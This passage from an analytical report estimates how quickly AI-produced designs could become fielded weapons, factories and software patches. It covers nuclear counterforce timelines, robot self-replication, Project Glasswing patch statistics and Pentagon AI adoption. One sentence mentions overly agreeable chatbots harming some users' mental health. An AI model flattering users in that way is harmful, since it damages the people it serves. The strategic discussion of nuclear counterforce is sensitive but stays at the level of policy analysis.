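But a country that knows how to find submarines still has to put sensors in the water or in orbit and train people to act on the results within minutes. Pimpale expects a network for tracking submarines to take two to four years. A network that used the discoveries of 2035 would be ready between 2037 and 2039, and the target country could respond in the meantime.

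The example also assumes that AI speeds up only the search. If AI improved quietening and decoys by the same factor, submarines might be no easier to find in 2040 than they are now.

### Whether construction can outrun the response

The two sides largely agree about what would settle the question. Pimpale calls mass production the central technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge needed to make thousands of reliable interceptors has never been written down. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. The answer therefore depends on whether the attacker can build and deploy the whole system, not just design it, before the target can protect enough of its weapons.

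All the times in this table are Pimpale's estimates, and they already assume a lot of help from AI.

| Step | Who takes it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Net tunnels and decoys for mobile launchers | Target | Weeks to months |
| First new surveillance satellites | Attacker | At least 1–2 years |
| Network for tracking submarines | Attacker | 2–4 years |
| Missile defence against a weakened strike | Attacker | 3–5 years |
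| New submarines | Either side | 5–7 years |

Pimpale estimates that the whole effort would take two to five years, but his own figures imply that any plan that needs the missile defence would take more than two.

The attacker's lead in AI has to last just as long. Pimpale puts the current US lead over China at about seven months. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would have equally good design tools more than two years before a three-year construction programme ended. He expects the lead to grow once better AI speeds up AI research, and his argument about China depends on that growth. Russia might never catch up, which makes it more vulnerable than China.

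Construction on this scale would be hard to hide. Putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit within four years would require factories to finish almost 70 a day. Assuming, for illustration, that one rocket could carry 100 of them, it would also take about five launches a week. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for Golden Dome was three years, long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

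This creates a problem for the surprise attack that Pimpale considers easiest, which works best when the target's launchers are in garrison and most of its submarines are in port. Years of building a missile shield would give the target a reason to disperse the launchers and send more submarines to sea. Pimpale acknowledges that missile defence suits an open build-up better than a secret one. He hopes that an openly superior attacker might make its rival give in without a war, but the rival would then have the whole construction period to prepare.

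Other preparations could be less visible. Pimpale suggests that a country could hide radar equipment in communications satellites. Winter-Levy points out that a rival might not notice if AI suddenly became much better at analysing intelligence that a state already collects. The arrival of superintelligence might not be obvious either. According to the West Point essay, British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but AI is unlikely to have an equivalent. A government that wants early warning should therefore watch interceptor factories, rocket launches and sensor networks as well as AI laboratories.

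The value of the warning depends on how soon the target understands what is being built. If construction takes four years and the target recognises its purpose after one, the target has three years to respond. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, or nearly 80 a year. At that pace, China could add more than 200 warheads in three years. It could put up nets and decoys much sooner, but it would not have time to build a new class of submarine.

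Warning can also make accidental war more likely, because a government that fears for its arsenal may let junior commanders launch weapons, or may prepare to fire at the first sign of attack. Moving mobile launchers faster also raises the risk of accidents.

If AI and automated factories cut construction from four years to six months, the target would have time for little more than nets, decoys and a higher state of alert. Anyone who claims that superintelligence would quickly defeat nuclear retaliation therefore has to explain how the attacker would make and launch the equipment that fast.

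## How long designs take to reach production and use in industry

An attacker with a superintelligence's designs for interceptors or drones would still have to manufacture them. In past emergencies, going from a usable design to large-scale output took roughly one to three years, even with almost unlimited money. Robots that build factories and other robots could make this much faster, but in late 2026 the best robots were only packing parts in car plants. Adoption times vary even more, since firms can install a software fix within weeks but have taken decades to reorganise factories around a new technology.

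### The steps and what intelligence can shorten

| Step | What more intelligence can shorten | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Choosing tests, analysing results, replacing some tests with simulation | The time an illness or a chemical reaction takes |
| Prototype | Drawings, machine instructions, fault-finding | Cutting, curing and assembling parts |
| Qualification (proving that the product is safe and reliable) | Test plans, paperwork, predicting failures | Endurance tests, legal notice periods |
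| Tooling | Designing moulds, dies and production lines | Making and installing them |
| Supply chain | Finding suppliers and substitute materials | Mining, refining, shipping, and suppliers' own building work |
| Volume production | Scheduling, diagnosing defects, training workers | The number of machines and their top speed |
| Adoption | Training, connecting old systems to new ones, redesigning work | Customers' consent, contracts, equipment with years of life left |

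Some experiments are needed before anyone can trust a design. A forecaster who has already counted them in the design interval should not count them again here.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much physical work slows research. It assigns a weight of 70% to thinking and 30% to physical labour and equipment, based on labour's share of US research spending. If research needed only thinking, making progress ten times faster would take about 21 times as much thinking. If it also needs physical labour and equipment, and the amount of those stays fixed, it would take about 80 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to supply far more thinking than that.

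The formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. That may be reasonable for a whole field, where researchers can reuse old data or move to problems that need fewer experiments, but it is less reasonable for a single product. A 1,000-hour endurance test takes about six weeks however clever the product's designer is, unless someone can show that a shorter, harsher test gives the same information.

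### Four cases with dates

| Case | Start | First working product | Approval or full production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Summer 1942, US Army takes over | July 1945 | A few bombs a month expected by autumn 1945 |
| B-24 bombers at Ford's Willow Run plant | Spring 1941, construction begins | Autumn 1942 | 1944, about one an hour |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | 13 January 2020, design finished | 7 February 2020, first batch for trials | 18 December 2020, US authorisation |
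| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | February 2021, candidate drug chosen | Phase 3 trial began September 2026 | Approval expected 2029–2030 |

About 84% of the Manhattan Project's spending went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced nuclear material, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, according to the Brookings Institution. A perfect bomb design in 1942 would have saved little time on the plutonium bomb, because the first Hanford plutonium reached Los Alamos only in February 1945. Better designs for the production plants would have saved more time.

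Even those designs would have needed full-scale trials. In September 1944, Hanford's first large reactor shut down soon after starting because one of its waste products was absorbing neutrons. The engineers had built about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and using them solved the problem. A superintelligence might have predicted the effect, but a cautious builder would still have wanted the spare channels.

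The B-24 bomber had flown in 1939, so the carmaker Ford started with a working aircraft. Its engineers still had to redraw the plans for mass production, make the dies and train a new workforce. Ford reached full output about three years after construction of its plant began.

Converting existing plants could be quicker. General Motors switched five car plants to naval aircraft in early 1942, and its first Wildcat fighter flew at the end of August. Grumman, which had designed the plane, supplied Wildcats held together with temporary screws so GM's staff could take them apart. The drawings evidently left out much of what workers needed to know. AI could now give workers much of that information through cameras and headsets, which would shorten training more than toolmaking.

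Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, then needed another 11 months to get US authorisation. Trials and review took up nearly all of the time after the first batch was made. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the US regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second, so about three months of waiting were unavoidable under those rules. The US government saved time by paying for manufacturing before the trial results were in.

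By the end of 2021, health workers had given about nine billion doses of COVID-19 vaccines of all types, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. This is also a favourable case for speed, because researchers had spent years on mRNA and related viruses before the outbreak.

Insilico Medicine used AI for much of the early work of finding the drug rentosertib, and took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a candidate for laboratory and animal tests. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) dates the start of the Phase 3 trial to 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expected approval to take another three to four years if all went well, which would be about nine years after the company chose the candidate.

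All four products worked or have done well so far, so a typical project would probably take longer. The cases still suggest where time might be saved. Suppose a hypothetical two-year programme has 10 months of engineering and paperwork and 14 months of building and testing. If AI cuts the first part by 90% and the second by 25%, the programme takes 11.5 months. Only one of those months is engineering and paperwork, so almost all further savings have to come from building and testing.

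### The case for an industrial explosion

Machines have automated many factory tasks, but output hasn't grown explosively because people still have to do the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI and dextrous robots would remove this limit if they could replace almost all skilled labour. Robots could then mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build the next factory. The paper calls this an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained increase in how fast industry grows.

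They offer two rough calculations. The first is about money:

1. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000.
2. It can work nearly all day and night, so it does the work of about five people on 40-hour weeks.
3. If each of those people would earn $50,000 a year, the robot's work is worth $250,000.
4. Power, maintenance and wear cost about $25,000 a year, which leaves $225,000.

The robot pays for itself in a little over five months. If its owner spends all the income on more robots at the same price, the number of robots doubles about twice a year.

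The result depends heavily on the robot working as well as a person. If it does half as much work per hour, the payback time rises to a year. At a tenth as much, it earns only enough to cover its running costs. A fast payback would make investors want more robots, but factories might not be able to deliver them. As robots become common, the price of the work they do should fall, which would lengthen the payback time.

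The second calculation uses construction times for new power plants and high-tech factories, which take about one to three years to build, ignoring permits, though Tesla's Shanghai plant took ten months. If an automated factory can build another like itself in two years, and three quarters of factories are doing so at any time, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

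A third estimate uses input-output tables, which are government records of what each industry buys from every other industry. Economists can use them to work out how much steel, machinery and electricity it takes to expand the whole economy, and then how fast the economy could grow if labour were free. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* finds that physical output would double roughly every year. Damon Binder reaches a similar figure in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

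A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the answer is so high. Suppose $300 of factories and equipment makes $150 of goods a year, and replacing worn-out equipment takes $15 of that. If owners invest the other $135 in more factories and equipment, the stock grows by 45% a year and doubles in under two years. If robots keep the same equipment running around the clock, and output and wear both double, the stock grows by 90% a year and doubles in about 13 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly, partly because people consume most of what it makes and partly because new factories need workers.

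Binder suggests that fast growth also favours cheap, disposable infrastructure, so builders might accept lower quality. If the economy doubles every year, it is 32 times larger after five years. A factory built today is a tiny part of the total by then, so it hardly needs to last longer.

Raw materials are a more distant limit. Binder doesn't consider them a hard barrier, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that industry has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, aluminium and silicon. Copper supply looks tighter. By their figures, raising the world's energy supply a hundredfold with solar power would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the estimated reserves and other resources. Industry would have to use poorer ores or find substitutes, and AI could help with both.

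Some organisms, such as fruit flies, can double their total mass in less than a week, much faster than any of these estimates. This is evidence that it is physically possible for complicated machinery to copy itself quickly, but nobody knows how to build an industrial version. Construction times are a better guide for forecasting the first few years.

### From a thousand units to a million

Suppose a country has 1,000 robots that can make more robots, and the number doubles every six months. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so the country passes a million after five years. The answer is proportional to the doubling time:

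| Doubling time | Basis | Time from 1,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Robot pays for itself | 5 years |
| 1 year | Input-output tables | 10 years |
| 2.5 years | Factories that build factories | 25 years |

These times are counted from when the first 1,000 units are working. If developing the robot and building the first plant take two years, the five-year case takes seven years in total.

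Half of the million robots come from the last doubling, so suppliers have to deliver as many motors, gears and batteries in the final six months as in the previous four and a half years. If they can keep up for only the first five doublings, and each of the last five takes a year, the total rises from five years to seven and a half.

Robot costs should fall as production grows. The price of solar panels has dropped by about 20% with each doubling of total production. If robot prices fell at the same rate, ten doublings would cut the price of a $100,000 robot to about $11,000.

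The doubling rule can also be too pessimistic, because existing factories could build robots too. A car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid robot, so a million robots contain roughly as much material as 100,000 cars, which a large car plant makes in less than a year. A government that converted existing plants, as the United States did in 1942, might reach a million robots well before the fifth year if it could get enough specialised parts. The doubling rule matters more for billions of robots, because existing factories are too small to make that many.

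### Robots and shortages in late 2026

Robots are some way from running this loop. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If that means four failures per 100 parts, a robot handling 1,000 parts in a shift would need help about 40 times. Failures compound in assembly, where a job with 20 steps, each with an independent 96% chance of success, would succeed only 44% of the time.

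The demonstration is still good evidence that general-purpose robots can do useful work in a real factory. Error rates may also fall quickly, because improving control is largely a software problem. But packing parts is a small share of the work of making a robot, and the six-month doubling time depends on robots being able to do nearly all of that work.

AI data centres are a test of how fast a rich industry can expand physically. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* found that they were being held back by late grid connections and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins finished chips to memory and to each other), as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what local grids could support.

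The agency expected data centres' electricity use to double by 2030 under governments' stated policies, a rate about a tenth of that in the six-month example. This suggests that money alone won't produce six-month doublings, but the forecast is for today's workforce and rules, so it doesn't refute the argument about robots. A robot factory would need many of the same transformers and chips as data centres, and would have to compete with them for supplies.

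AI could ease some shortages by redesigning equipment around parts that are easier to get, or by finding spare capacity on the grid. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a country willing to waive permits could grow so fast that it would soon have most of the world's industry. Binder likewise thinks competition would make it hard for countries to choose slow growth. That pressure could lead countries to remove legal delays, but they would still have to wait for imported equipment.

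### The case for slow adoption

A working, available product may still take years to change what firms do. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted them 45 years after invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies. Much of the lag reflects slow spread between countries, so the average is a weaker guide to how fast a leading country would adopt a technology.

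Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, apply this history to AI and expect its transformative effects to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four stages in their argument:

1. **Invention** of new methods, such as ways to train models.
2. **Innovation**, when developers turn a method into a useful product.
3. **Adoption**, when people and firms choose to use it.
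4. **Diffusion**, when organisations, laws and habits change to suit it.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that each stage needs feedback from the later ones, so a laboratory can't rush through the first two alone. Its main example is self-driving cars. Waymo's cars go back about 20 years, and much of that time was spent learning from real roads. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan also stressed the gap between models and products, because testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful.

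The main historical analogy is the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor note that motors arrived in the 1880s, but factories didn't get large productivity gains until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and owners were reluctant to abandon old ones that still made money.

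In 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code without significantly speeding up the company's AI progress, which looks a little like the first stage of electrification.

According to Prospect, a British magazine, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training them. This suggests that AI can do some of a profession's tasks without replacing the profession. It is weak evidence of slow adoption, because the clinic adopted AI readily.

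Many people can also adopt a technology but use it for little of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but people used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The implied gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, equivalent to saving a quarter of the hours in which people used it. These figures are more than two years old, and AI agents now do much longer tasks.

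### Whether AI workers could reorganise firms faster

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor choose measures that make adoption look slow. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer did. The reply also argues that a slow transformation could still be unlike any earlier one.

A stronger objection is that AI, unlike an electric motor, could help its owner reorganise the work around it. Capable AI workers could map how a firm operates, write the new software, train the staff and manage the change. They would also arrive already trained, and once one copy had learned a job, others could start it immediately. New firms could avoid having to reorganise by building around AI from the beginning, as new factories did with electric motors.

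The best evidence on how quickly industry can put new designs to use comes from software, where Anthropic handed most of its coding to AI in less than a year and a half. Few firms know AI as well, and most can't test their products as cheaply, so Anthropic's experience probably shows how fast adoption can be under very good conditions.

AI workers can do less about delays caused by other people. A hospital may have to wait for a regulator, an airline for its insurer, and a factory owner for customers to approve a changed part. Some problems appear only once many people use a technology. The companion guide to the essay AI as Normal Technology cites the harm that overly agreeable chatbots have done to some users' mental health, which surprised most observers. A superintelligence might foresee more of these effects, but a cautious firm would probably still begin with a trial.

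Planners should estimate adoption time separately for each product, based on who has to agree and what they have to replace. Decades is a sensible guess when an industry must rebuild its plants and rules around something new, but far too long for an improved version of a product that firms already use.

### Project Glasswing as a test of defensive adoption

Software patches should be among the fastest defences to adopt, since they cost almost nothing to copy and need no factory. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and fix flaws in important software. It started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced about 150 more in over 15 countries.

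In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. However, Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that most partners' fixes don't appear in the public figures. Outsiders can follow only the work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

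For that part, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a site for security specialists, preserves some of the figures from May.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |

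Between those dates, AI found about 91 suspected flaws a day. Anthropic and its partners reported 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the 4,458 reports without a known patch, although some will turn out to be duplicates or not worth fixing.

#### Where the time goes

People are the bottleneck at each step after discovery. Outside security firms reproduce a flaw, judge its severity and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 94% of them, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Another 3,225 reports went to maintainers without the same independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

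Writing a patch can be quick. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. The usual wait is probably longer, because the programme was young and the average left out slow patches that were still unfinished. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The 90 days that developers normally get before details become public can't explain the November figures, although Anthropic also explained in May that many reports were still within that period. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those reports more than five months later. Anthropic may have missed some patches that maintainers released without an announcement.

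Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was harsher about the results, complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The dashboard now publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so outsiders can later check that the company hasn't altered the details.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. That count rose by 15 between 8 September and 2 November, while Anthropic added 11,813 findings. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the figure of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never replied. The figure of 629 is the better measure of repaired software. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

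VulnCheck's complaint about quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity. Duplicates in the ledger also rose from two to well over 1,600 in two months. Someone else may find and fix a flaw while it waits in a queue to be reported.

#### Faster ways to fix software

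Firms that own their code can move much faster. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used another of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is over 700 a week, about 30 times the later open-source rate. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but firms are probably faster mainly because they can assign their own staff to the work instead of having to persuade volunteers.

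The open-source world has started to reorganise too:

- Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, combines duplicate reports and sends maintainers patches in batches. By late June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).
- Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security work in August, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).
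- In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offered projects free, regular scans, while acknowledging that human checking was still the bottleneck.
- GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, as described by Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

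These changes came within months, which supports the view that institutions can adapt quickly when a bottleneck is obvious. Their success will depend on how many patches maintainers accept. Software helps only once operators install it, even if it has machine-checked proofs.

#### From patched to installed

Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. The best available figures on installation come from Verizon's 2026 data-breach report, which covers November 2024 to October 2025 and so predates Mythos. According to CPO Magazine, organisations had patched only 26% of the critical flaws on the US government's list of those that attackers were already using. The median time to patch was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier, while the number of critical flaws to patch had grown by half.

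When everything goes well, developers might take about two weeks to patch a serious flaw, and installing the patch on a typical system might take another six weeks. Checking and reporting the flaw adds to that time. Many flaws take far longer to fix or never get fixed.

A released patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. If AI lets them build a working attack within a day, unpatched systems will be exposed for most of those six weeks. Automatic updates and faster testing by operators may therefore save more time than a better tool for finding flaws. Power stations and factories are harder to update because operators may have to stop equipment first.

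## How long militaries take to field and absorb new weapons

An armed force still has to learn to use a new weapon after receiving it, so its timetable has two parts, delivery and absorption. Delivery covers setting the requirement, funding, testing and purchase. Absorption covers training, maintenance, doctrine (the agreed way of fighting with the weapon) and command. Fielding includes delivery and the early part of absorption, but learning to fight well with the weapon can take much longer.

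The United States has recently taken 11 years on average to field a major new weapon, though its fastest Cold War programmes took four or five. Ukrainian units have put modified drones into combat within weeks. As in industry, superintelligence would probably shorten the engineering more than the other steps.

### What the US acquisition clocks count

The latest US figures come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its main measure is the time from a programme's official start to "initial operational capability", when some units have the weapon and can operate and maintain it. The 43 major programmes that had reached this point took an average of 132 months. Another 17 that hadn't reached it were expected to take 149 months.

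These times exclude research before the official start and the time needed to equip the rest of the force. The averages also exclude failed programmes, such as the M-10 Booker armoured vehicle, which the US Army cancelled after more than seven years of development. The 149-month figure is probably too low, because eight programmes had postponed tests or reviews in the past year without moving their final date. The first Columbia-class submarine is officially six months late in reaching initial capability, but its construction is at least 18 months behind the contract schedule.

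The Pentagon also has a faster route, the "middle tier of acquisition", for weapons that it expects to prototype or field within five years. Those five years can start after a programme joins the route and end before troops have anything to use. For some early programmes, they start when the Pentagon first commits money, so the five years for the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle, which joined in 2018, began in 2021. The project to give the B-52 bomber new engines has left the route, but is now expected to reach initial capability 14 years after joining it.

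Unproven technology is a major cause of these delays. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that GAO examined joined the fast route with immature technologies. The F-15EX, an updated version of an existing fighter, started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years.

Designs that work the first time could therefore save years, but auditors generally count a technology as mature only after a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. Few programmes are ready to replace prototype tests with simulation. Only four of 48 were developing or planning a full "digital twin", a computer model that receives live data from the real weapon.

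### Atlas and Polaris

The United States built Atlas, its first intercontinental missile, and Polaris, its first submarine-launched nuclear missile, in at most about half the time that major programmes take now.

| Programme | Clock starts | First units ready | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Mid-1954, Air Force sets up a special office | October 1959, first missile on alert | About 5¼ years |
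| Polaris | December 1956, Navy chooses its own solid-fuel missile | November 1960, first submarine patrol | Just under 4 years |
| 43 recent major programmes | Official programme start | Initial operational capability | 11 years on average |

Both had top priority, ample money and a single office with authority to make decisions. The Air Force designed and tested Atlas while building bases and training crews, so it began absorbing the missile before delivery was complete. It also paid for a second missile, Titan, in case Atlas failed.

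The Navy saved time on Polaris by accepting a shorter range than it had first wanted. It also took an attack submarine that was already under construction, cut it in two and added a section for 16 missiles, instead of designing a new submarine. It already had nuclear submarine crews, and it assigned two to each missile boat so that the boat could spend more time at sea.

Fielding these missiles quickly had drawbacks. The Air Force retired Atlas by 1965, partly because newer missiles were easier to keep ready. Engineers later found that a safety device in many early Polaris warheads could prevent them from exploding. The full fleet also took longer to field than the first submarine. The last of the 41 US missile submarines built in this period entered service in 1967, more than ten years after Polaris began.

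A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might well start a programme like these. The four to five years include development, so a programme that began with a finished design would take less time. It is uncertain how much less, because construction and training overlapped with development.

### Drone design cycles in Ukraine

The fastest military design cycles of recent years have been in Ukraine. When Russian jamming broke the radio links to small drones, engineers could change the frequencies or software within days or weeks. The defence analyst Daniel Patt told Congress in 2024 that a new weapon there was most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appeared. He said the hit rate of GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells fell from about 70% to 6% in six weeks.

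Hardware changes took longer to spread. In spring 2024, Russian units began using drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. About a year later, both armies had large numbers of them. The idea was simple and the drones already existed, but makers needed a supply of light cable and pilots had to learn to fly without snagging it.

Manufacturers delivered quickly because they used commercial parts and heard directly from the units using their drones. In 2025, Ukraine also opened an online market where units could order drones with points earned for confirmed hits, which let them specify what they needed and buy it in one step.

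Absorption was slower. Ukraine set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems only in 2024, two years into the full-scale war, although individual units had experimented with them from the start. The cycles of a few weeks also describe changes to small, cheap drones that fly short distances, so they are poor evidence about how soon a navy could field a new submarine, or even a drone that has to cross hundreds of miles of ocean.

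### The US Replicator programme

In August 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, an attempt to apply lessons from Ukraine by fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap uncrewed systems within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline of August 2025, it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former defence official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

The exact number is secret. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports more favourably that thousands more drones were on contract, which suggests that the Pentagon could still meet the target, but late. The Washington Times (2025) reports supporters' claim that Replicator's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys new systems. If the new methods are better, they should eventually produce faster deliveries, which would be evidence for that claim.

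Several causes probably contributed to the shortfall:

- The programme was small. The Pentagon sought $300 million from existing budgets and received another $200 million for 2024, together less than 0.1% of a year's defence spending.
- The normal buying system was too slow. The analyst Bill Greenwalt warned Congress in October 2023 that it could meet such a schedule only in very limited circumstances and outside the usual budget rules. Some potential suppliers found the Pentagon's approach disorganised and confusing.
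- The products had problems. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some drones were unreliable, and that others were too expensive or too slow to make in large numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different companies.

The Congressional Research Service also asks how the military would absorb thousands of drones, including how many people it would take to operate them, how to train those people, and whether the services need new drone branches. These questions would have remained even if all the drones had arrived on time.

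Replicator has since passed to a new group under US Special Operations Command. It had less than two years to deliver, according to the radio station WJBC's account of the Journal report, so its deadline falls before autumn 2027. The programme's record so far suggests that a rich country in peacetime can field hundreds of modified drones in two years, but that thousands take longer.

### Money and organisational change

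In his adoption-capacity theory, the political scientist Michael Horowitz uses two factors to explain why some militaries adopt an innovation faster than others (*The Diffusion of Military Power*, 2010). The first is financial intensity, meaning how much each unit costs and whether civilian demand helps pay for the technology. The second is organisational capital, meaning how able a force is to change. Horowitz expects change to be easier for forces that experiment, define their main task broadly and have fewer long-established interests to protect.

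The theory predicts that expensive weapons which fit existing habits will spread mainly among rich countries. Weapons that require people to reorganise will spread more slowly, and a rich military may do worse than a more flexible one.

Laser-guided bombs are a good example of rapid adoption. The US Air Force and Texas Instruments took them from early development to combat trials in Vietnam in about three years, by 1968. The weapon was a kit that fitted onto an ordinary bomb, so the Air Force could keep its aircraft, bases and most of its training. In 1972, these bombs brought down the Thanh Hoa bridge, which had survived hundreds of earlier attack flights.

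Navies took much longer to absorb aircraft carriers. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but carriers didn't become the dominant warships until the early 1940s. The ships were expensive, and navies had to give aviators a central role in fleets that battleship officers had led. In the 1920s, Captain Joseph Reeves roughly tripled the number of aircraft that the US carrier *Langley* could operate, largely by changing how crews parked, launched and recovered them. Britain gave control of its naval aircraft to the Royal Air Force for most of the interwar period, which held back this kind of learning.

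Both cases fit the theory, but neither is a clean test. Early naval aircraft were too weak to sink a well-defended battleship, so technology caused part of the 20-year delay. Precision weapons started quickly but spread unevenly. Only about 8% of the munitions that US-led forces dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with about two thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pilots could learn to drop guided bombs fairly quickly, but building the intelligence and planning system to supply thousands of precise targets took decades. Cheaper guidance kits that worked through cloud also helped increase the use of guided weapons.

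The theory is better at ranking innovations than at predicting dates, and organisational capital is hard to measure in advance. The theory could still help planners judge a superintelligence's designs. Cheap manufacturing would lower the financial barrier, and planners could then ask whether a weapon helps people do their existing jobs or changes who does what.

### How quickly armed forces take up frontier AI

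The best current evidence on software comes from AI. The AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026 by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, told the department's AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It also called for measuring how fast projects deploy, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive rules not required by law.

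The main delivery route is GenAI.mil, a platform for the department's three million military, civilian and contract staff. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had 1.1 million unique users after two months (Breaking Defense, 2026). A senior official said it had more than two million users in a single week in September (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). Regular use has probably more than doubled, because the earlier figure appears to count everyone who had ever tried the site.

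Some of those users already knew similar tools. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* reports that an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT had reached 700,000 users before it closed to make way for the new platform. The Army had blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in 2025, so one service could still block a tool that was popular in another.

New suppliers have taken much longer than 30 days to reach users. On 9 February, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan to add ChatGPT to the platform. In June, officials expected a launch in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). ChatGPT went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. This delay doesn't show that the Pentagon missed its target, because the 30 days run from a model's public release and adding a new supplier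 is harder than updating an existing one. There is no public record of how often the department meets the target.

Security testing causes some of the delay. According to a former official cited by Military Times (2026), it involves both the Pentagon's network agency and the National Security Agency. The resulting approval covers only unclassified work, including some that is sensitive.

Contract disputes can cause delays that better technology won't fix. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, and the department ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) dates the order to about six months before the end of August and reports that a federal judge later ruled against the department's actions. *DOD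 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work to other suppliers by October. Even a fast-tracked replacement was taking about seven months.

#### From access to changed work

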